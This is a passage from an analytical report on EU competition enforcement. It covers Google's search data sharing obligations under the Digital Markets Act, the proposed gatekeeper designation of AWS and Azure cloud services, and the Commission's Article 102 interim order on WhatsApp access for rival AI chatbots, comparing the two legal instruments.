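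Google's data licensing programme had only one licensee, which had acquired just a small sample. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, which draws on the Commission's published reasoning, explains why. Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed 90 to 100% of unique queries and 30 to 40% of the total volume. Small search engines most need help with rare searches, because they seldom see them. The data was on average four and a half months old, and a full quarter of data cost roughly €1.6 million to €9.9 million.

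Under the July 2026 decision, Google must share the data it collects to improve its own search engine, as far as anonymisation allows. This includes the position of each result, how long people looked at it and whether they scrolled or clicked back. Google must supply the data in daily batches, with the shortest delay that is technically feasible but no less than seven days. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The Commission concluded that Gemini is another way to access Google Search but left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to further talks.

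Chatbots can receive the data if they search the web. Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants and cannot handle searches for a particular site. The Commission answered that they can provide links to such sites, and that a chatbot's search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages like any other search engine. The language model then writes an answer from the results, a process developers call grounding. The Commission's reading is reasonable because the definition of a search engine allows results in any format. But a chatbot maker that claims the data as a search engine will find it hard to deny being one if the Commission later considers it for designation.

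An applicant for Google's search data needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, a recipient can use the data to improve its ranking or index, but it can't systematically copy Google's results or train a general-purpose AI model on the data. The decision could therefore help a chatbot find current information better without adding to its underlying model's training data.

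### Anonymisation and price

Google must first remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times from each record. It must then remove searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and account numbers. Finally, it must make details such as location less precise until at least 1,000 users share each combination of location, device type and language, up from 50 in the draft. Google may link a person's searches only in chains of up to three. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data, must not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before they receive any data and every year afterwards.

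Google objects that contracts cannot make data anonymous. It reads the law as requiring that nobody be able to identify a user from the data by the time it leaves Google. In April 2026 it told Politico that its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches to named people under the draft rules. Google later proposed 60 days of further development and 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because this would have overrun its six-month limit.

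The final rules are much stricter than the earlier version Google said it had broken, but some doubt remains about whether they are strict enough. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a largely favourable commentary, points out that a search made up entirely of common words can still be unique. It also questions whether the DMA can have a weaker standard of anonymisation than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The six-month deadline keeps specification fast but made further testing harder, although the Commission can reopen the decision if new tests show that the measures fail.

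The price depends on Google's cost of sharing the data, not on the data's value. If preparing and sending the data costs *C* a year and requires extra capital *K*, Google may charge its licensees a total of *C* + *rK*, where *r* is at most Google's average cost of capital. If *C* were €10 million, *K* €20 million and *r* 10%, ten similar licensees would pay €1.2 million each. In exceptional cases, such as when a licensee is large enough to meet the gatekeeper thresholds, Google may add a margin.

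The US technology policy think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026) that the broad access in the draft would let rivals free-ride on Google's investment and would discourage innovation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argued instead that sharing should reduce the advantage Google gets from its scale. The free-riding is limited because Google keeps its algorithms and recipients get access for at most five years. But because the price is low, Google has little to gain from selling the data and something to lose from stronger rivals, so it has an incentive to delay, as the Wolters Kluwer commentary observes. Sharing must start in January 2027, but the decision provides no interim access if a dispute over price continues past that date.

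### Training AI on users' data

The ban on training general-purpose models applies to companies that receive Google's search data. Article 5(2) governs what a gatekeeper may do with its own users' data. Without users' consent, a gatekeeper may not combine their data across services or use data from a designated service in services it provides separately. The GDPR sometimes allows a company to process data without consent because of its legitimate interests, but Article 5(2) does not accept that justification, so offering an opt-out is not enough where the article applies.

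In May 2025, a German court considered whether the DMA's restriction on combining personal data across services applies to AI training. Meta planned to train its AI on adult users' public posts from Facebook and Instagram, which are separately designated services, unless the users objected. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. The court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests under the GDPR. It found no combination of data under the DMA because Meta did not intend to link an individual's Facebook data to their Instagram data.

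This reading fits the history of the rule, which grew out of a German case about Facebook's detailed profiles of its users. But the wording of Article 5(2) is broader. It refers to combining personal data from different services, and doesn't mention profiles or require the data to belong to the same person. One of its aims is to stop gatekeepers from gaining an advantage over rivals by accumulating data, and a large training set can provide that advantage without identifying anyone. The ban on using data in separate services may be a bigger obstacle for Meta, since it doesn't require the data to be combined. It would then matter whether Meta AI is a separate service or part of Instagram.

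The ruling is also provisional. The court noted that there was no case law on the point and that it could not consult the Commission in urgent proceedings. The ruling does not bind the Commission. The Commission's Article 5(2) decision against Meta in April 2025 concerned personalised advertising, so it does not settle the question of training.

### How long the duties took to have an effect

| Event | Approximate months after 7 March 2024 |
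|---|---|
| Apple specification decision, March 2025 | 12 |
| Fines for Apple and Meta, April 2025 | 13 |
| Google specification decisions on Android and search data, July 2026 | 28 |
| Fines for Google, July 2026 | 28 |
| Start of the new search data sharing, January 2027 | 34 |
| Main deadline for Android, August 2027 | 41 |
| Deadline for several wake words at once, August 2028 | 53 |

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about outside offers. The decision on search results does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports only that Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them and that talks will continue.

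Those principles may not affect every AI answer. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, the Commission treats part of a results page as a separate service if it lets people compare offers and start a purchase, or if its content comes from a selected group of suppliers instead of the whole web. A summary of ordinary web pages would probably still count as search. If AI Mode let people compare hotels and start a booking, it would look much more like the services the Commission fined Google over.

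The duties proved self-executing in the legal sense. The Commission counted Google's breach from 7 March 2024, not from the day it explained what Google had done wrong, and it rejected Google's argument that the Commission had to show harm. The investigation took about 28 months, well over the DMA's target but less than half as long as the comparable stage of the Google Shopping case.

In practice, though, Google's first compliance measures were incomplete. Its 2025 and 2026 annual reports recorded no further changes to the search ranking measures it had introduced in March 2024, and its data programme attracted almost nobody. The table can't show how often compliance is incomplete, because duties that gatekeepers carry out without argument don't lead to decisions. It also overstates the delay for some Android features. Google launched Magic Cue, which makes unprompted suggestions, only in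 August 2025, so it couldn't have shared that feature earlier.

The penalties help explain the waiting. The €460 million fine comes to about €16 million for each of the 28 months of the breach, and was about 0.13% of the yearly turnover of Google's parent, Alphabet. The Commission kept the fine far below the ceiling partly because this was one of its first decisions under the DMA. If Google does not comply within 60 days of the decision, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to about €49 million a day.

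## Cloud designation and competition cases, where the automatic rules stop (2025 to 2026)

The DMA's duties apply automatically only after the Commission has designated a service, and they cover only the conduct listed in the law. Cloud computing, which many AI developers depend on, has been one of the law's ten service categories since 2022, but at the start of December 2026 the Commission had not designated any cloud service. WhatsApp was designated, but none of the listed duties clearly barred its owner, Meta, from shutting out rival chatbots. To act in either situation, the Commission had to build a case about the particular company.

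### Why the thresholds missed cloud computing

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and few developers can build the data centres for them. Many rent computing power from the three largest providers, which the industry calls hyperscalers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. These developers keep paying after training ends, because the model also needs servers to produce each answer. All three providers also compete with these customers by selling their own AI models, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI.

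According to the European Commission, respondents to the AI survey for the DMA review worried that this dependence would lock AI companies in, and many asked for the major cloud services to be designated. A smaller group was less concerned because they did not think cloud markets were prone to tipping.

In 2023, however, none of the major cloud providers notified the Commission, telling it that they did not meet the thresholds. Whether they do depends on how the DMA's Annex counts users. If a bank with five million customers runs its app on Azure, Azure would probably count one end user, the bank, instead of five million, because the customers deal with the bank and pay Microsoft nothing. The bank would not also count as a business user, because it does not offer cloud services of its own. This method works for app stores, but it gives a cloud provider a low user count however many people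 rely on the services it hosts.

### The case for designating AWS and Azure

Article 3(8) lets the Commission designate a company that does not meet the quantitative thresholds but still meets the three requirements behind them. This qualitative designation requires a market investigation under Article 17. The Commission considers the company's size, number of users, network effects, advantages of scale and scope, lock-in and switching costs, and whether the company also operates at other levels of the market. The Act gives no formula for combining these factors, and the Commission cannot rely on a presumption.

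On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure, with help from the Dutch competition authority. It left out Google Cloud, the third-largest provider in Europe. Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying Google was playing "a less important role for now".

The Commission told Amazon and Microsoft on 25 June 2026 that it was inclined to designate them. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) summarises the evidence. AWS is the largest cloud service in the EU, Azure is the second largest, and both have led the market for many years. Their capacity and investment seem to have grown well beyond their competitors'. Customers appear to face lock-in and high switching costs. AI tools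 and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud, and the two services appear to keep much of the new demand that AI creates.

Two of the three requirements seem likely to be met. Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services, which shows their impact on the internal market, and their years as market leaders are good evidence of an entrenched position. The third requirement, that the service be an important gateway between businesses and their customers, is harder to meet. A shop that leaves Amazon's marketplace loses the people who browse there, but if it moves its website from AWS to another host, its customers can visit the same address and may not notice the change. The evidence on switching costs shows that businesses depend on AWS, but a business can depend on a supplier, such as its electricity company, that is not a gateway to its customers.

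The Commission can respond that the law lists cloud computing among its core platform services, so the legislature must have thought a cloud provider could be a gateway, and a reading that excluded all of them would leave the category empty. A business that can't afford to switch cloud providers also depends on its current one to reach customers online. The strength of this second argument depends on how hard it is to switch, and the Commission announced its findings without market shares or estimates of switching costs.

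Amazon replied that the Commission had disregarded the range of cloud services available in Europe and that the EU already regulates cloud through the Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data and switching between cloud providers. Foo reports in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* that Microsoft complained that ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini" would tilt the market. This is a weak defence, since Google's growth does not show that Azure is unimportant, but it identifies a drawback of qualitative designation. The numerical thresholds apply equally to every company, while under qualitative designation the Commission chooses whom to investigate, and a close rival may stay free of the duties for years.

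The law's 12-month target expired on 18 November 2026. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a draft decision whose timing could slip. It did slip, and the decision was still pending on 6 December. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the Commission would designate AWS and Azure, but that the Commission had announced nothing.

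### Which duties fit a cloud contract

The DMA's duties grew mostly out of cases about shops, search engines and phones, but some of them suit cloud computing well. Article 6(2), for example, bans gatekeepers from using business users' non-public data to compete with those users. A cloud provider can see how much computing power an AI developer buys and how quickly its usage grows, which would be useful if the provider sells a competing model. The Annex's narrow definition of a business user applies only to the thresholds, so this duty would protect any company that uses the cloud to serve its own customers.

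The data portability rules fit cloud services less well. Articles 6(9) and 6(10) give users free and continuous access to their data on every designated service. A hypothetical company with 400 terabytes on AWS might pay €50 per terabyte, or €20,000, to move its data elsewhere. It would also have to rewrite its software, which relies on Amazon's own databases and tools. If that took four engineers half a year, at €100,000 a year each, it would cost €200,000. Free portability would therefore remove about 9% of the cost of leaving. The Data Act will ban switching charges from 12 January 2027 anyway, and it also covers smaller providers, so Amazon's complaint about overlap is fair here. The complaint is weaker for Article 6(2), because the Data Act's rules for cloud providers are mainly about switching.

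Interoperability is the main gap in the DMA's obligations for cloud services. Article 6(7) was written for operating systems and virtual assistants, although news reports on the investigations commonly list interoperability among the duties that would follow designation. One sentence in the article also refers to features outside the operating system, and a cloud customer might try to rely on it. Even that generous reading would only give an outside database company the same access to AWS features as Amazon's own database has, and software built for AWS still wouldn't run on Azure.

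The rule on tying also fits poorly. Article 5(8) stops a gatekeeper from making people sign up for another of its core platform services. If Microsoft sold its business software more cheaply to companies that ran it on Azure, it would not be requiring anyone to sign up, and business software is not one of the ten categories of core platform services.

The Commission seems to have expected some of this. On the same day as the other two, it opened a third investigation, under Article 19, into whether the duties work for cloud services in general. The investigation covers interoperability between clouds, business users' access to data, tying and bundling, and unbalanced contract terms. The Commission's *Roundtables* (2026) announced expert meetings for 1 July 2026 on subjects including interoperability and the financial conditions of cloud contracts. The final report is due by 18 May 2027, 18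 months after the investigation opened. PPC Land's *EU opens cloud gatekeeper probes for Amazon and Microsoft* notes that a delegated act could follow. The Commission might use one to extend the interoperability duty to cloud services. A new rule on discounts would be harder to present as an update and might need legislation.

The timing is awkward because if the Commission designated AWS and Azure in December 2026, the existing duties would bind them in June 2027, about a month after the deadline for the report on whether those duties are appropriate.

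### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

When the cloud investigations opened, an expert in Tech Policy Press' *Cloud services face scrutiny under the Digital Markets Act* called for more action under Article 102, to avoid being tied to the narrower DMA. An Article 102 case was already developing. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that use WhatsApp. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers, but a company whose product was an AI assistant could no longer offer it on WhatsApp, which left users with Meta's own assistant.

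WhatsApp is a designated service, but the DMA's duties do not fit this conduct. Article 7 requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other messaging services, and a chatbot maker probably does not provide one. Article 6(12) requires fair terms of access for businesses, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. Article 6(5) bans self-preferencing in ranking, but Meta removed its rivals rather than ranking them lower.

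The Commission therefore opened an Article 102 investigation in December 2025, on the theory that Meta was using its position in messaging to keep competitors out of the young market for AI assistants. Meta then offered to let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

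On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The order was the Commission's first interim measure since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The Commission can impose such measures before it finishes a case if it finds an infringement at first sight and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

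Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach" that lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. But the Commission restored Meta's own earlier terms, under which some messages were already free. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the full decision. Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that its fees had restored meaningful access. The Commission had to address these arguments, and it rejected all three.

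The Italian competition authority moved faster. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building its assistant into WhatsApp, and it extended the case to the new terms in November and ordered Meta to suspend them in December. The Commission left Italy out of its own investigation to avoid overlap, so rival assistants were protected in Italy almost six months earlier than in the rest of the EU. The EU gave such differences between countries as one of its reasons for adopting the DMA.

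### Google's use of online content

On 9 December 2025 the Commission opened another Article 102 investigation, into Google's use of online content for AI. Google writes AI Overviews and AI Mode answers partly from publishers' pages. The Commission is concerned that publishers get no appropriate payment and cannot refuse without losing their place in Google Search, which many of them depend on. It is also concerned that people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use their data, including for training AI, while YouTube's rules keep rival AI developers from training on the same videos. These practices could therefore harm both content creators and Google's competitors. Opening the case was not a finding that Google broke the law, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it.

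The DMA offers publishers limited help with this. Article 6(2) protects only non-public data, which excludes published articles, and Article 5(2) protects only personal data. Some respondents to the AI survey wanted the Commission to extend the fair-access duty in Article 6(12) to content licences, which suggests they did not think the duty already covered such licences. The DMA offers more help to publishers that Google demotes in its search results, and the Commission opened a DMA investigation into such demotion in November 2025.

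An effects analysis may be the better approach for AI answers. AI answers save readers time, and some publishers may gain from being cited in them. A flat ban would leave no room to consider these benefits, while under Article 102 Google can present them as a justification. But publishers that close during the delay will gain nothing from the decision.

### How the two instruments compare

| | DMA | Article 102 |
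|---|---|---|
| Speed | Duties bind six months after designation, but qualitative designation and disputes over compliance can take more than a year | Usually several years; about six months for the WhatsApp interim order |
| What the Commission must prove | That the company is a gatekeeper, unless it meets the thresholds; then only the conduct | Dominance, abuse and effects; for an interim order, an infringement at first sight and urgency |
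| Companies that are not gatekeepers | Out of reach | Within reach if they are dominant |
| New practices | Covered only if they fit the wording of a duty | Covered if they are abusive |
| Risk of banning useful conduct | Higher, because there is no efficiency defence | Lower in a full case, higher under an interim order |

OpenAI and Anthropic are not gatekeepers, so only Article 102 could apply to them. But because there are three strong suppliers of frontier models, the Commission would struggle to show that any one of them was dominant. Dominance would also be hard to show in cloud computing, because two competing firms can't normally each be dominant in the same market. Under the DMA, however, the Commission can designate both AWS and Azure.

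Interim orders also change the earlier error-cost calculation, in which *p* was the chance of harm, *H* the yearly damage and *B* the yearly benefit. Suppose an authority issues an interim order after *t* years and reaches the right final decision after *T* years. Without the order, the expected loss is *p* × *H* × *T*. With it, the expected loss is *p* × *H* × *t* before the order plus (1 − *p*) × *B* × (*T* − *t*) after it. The order lowers the expected loss when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *B*.

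That is also the condition for preferring a flat ban in a market that can tip. But a mistaken interim order ends with the final decision, while a mistaken ban stays until someone changes the law. An authority that has examined one company's conduct should also have a better estimate of *p* than a legislature writing rules in advance. In the WhatsApp case, a mistaken order would give Meta's rivals free access for up to three years. If the Commission had waited and turned out to be right, some of those rivals might have been gone.

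Interim orders can't replace the DMA, though. The Commission has used them very rarely, and each one needs its own evidence of urgency. They suit a sudden exclusion like Meta's much better than a practice that has gone on for a decade.

### Would case-by-case enforcement have cost more?

In its April 2026 review, the European Commission claimed that competition cases could have achieved the DMA's benefits only at a higher cost to companies and authorities, and over a much longer time, "if at all possible". The Commission was judging a law that it proposed and enforces. The only support it cites is the impact assessment it wrote in 2020 to justify the proposal, and it gives no estimate of the costs on either side.

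The best evidence on speed comes from Apple, which the Commission fined under both Article 102 and the DMA for similar restrictions on telling customers about outside offers. The Article 102 case took almost 45 months, from June 2020 to March 2024. The DMA case took 13 months, from March 2024 to April 2025. The comparison somewhat overstates the DMA's speed advantage, because the Commission already knew how Apple's rules worked by the second case. Even so, a difference of more than two and a half years is hard to explain by experience alone.

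By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance investigations and four specification proceedings, for seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services. It can also point to changes that needed no formal case. Microsoft let users reassign the keyboard key that opens its Copilot assistant to another AI service, and more than 40 companies, most small or medium-sized, had built gatekeepers' new data portability tools into their products. Under Article 102 the Commission would probably never have opened a case about the Copilot key, and it might have needed a separate case for each such change.

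The claim about companies' costs is much weaker. Under the DMA, every gatekeeper must pay to comply with every duty that applies to its services, even where its conduct was harmless, whereas in a competition case only the companies under investigation pay for lawyers and remedies. Case-by-case enforcement would cost companies more only if the Commission brought very many cases, and its record suggests that it would not have. A fair comparison would also have to value the benefits lost by bringing fewer cases, and any useful features that gatekeepers delayed or withdrew because of the DMA, but the Commission did not attempt this.
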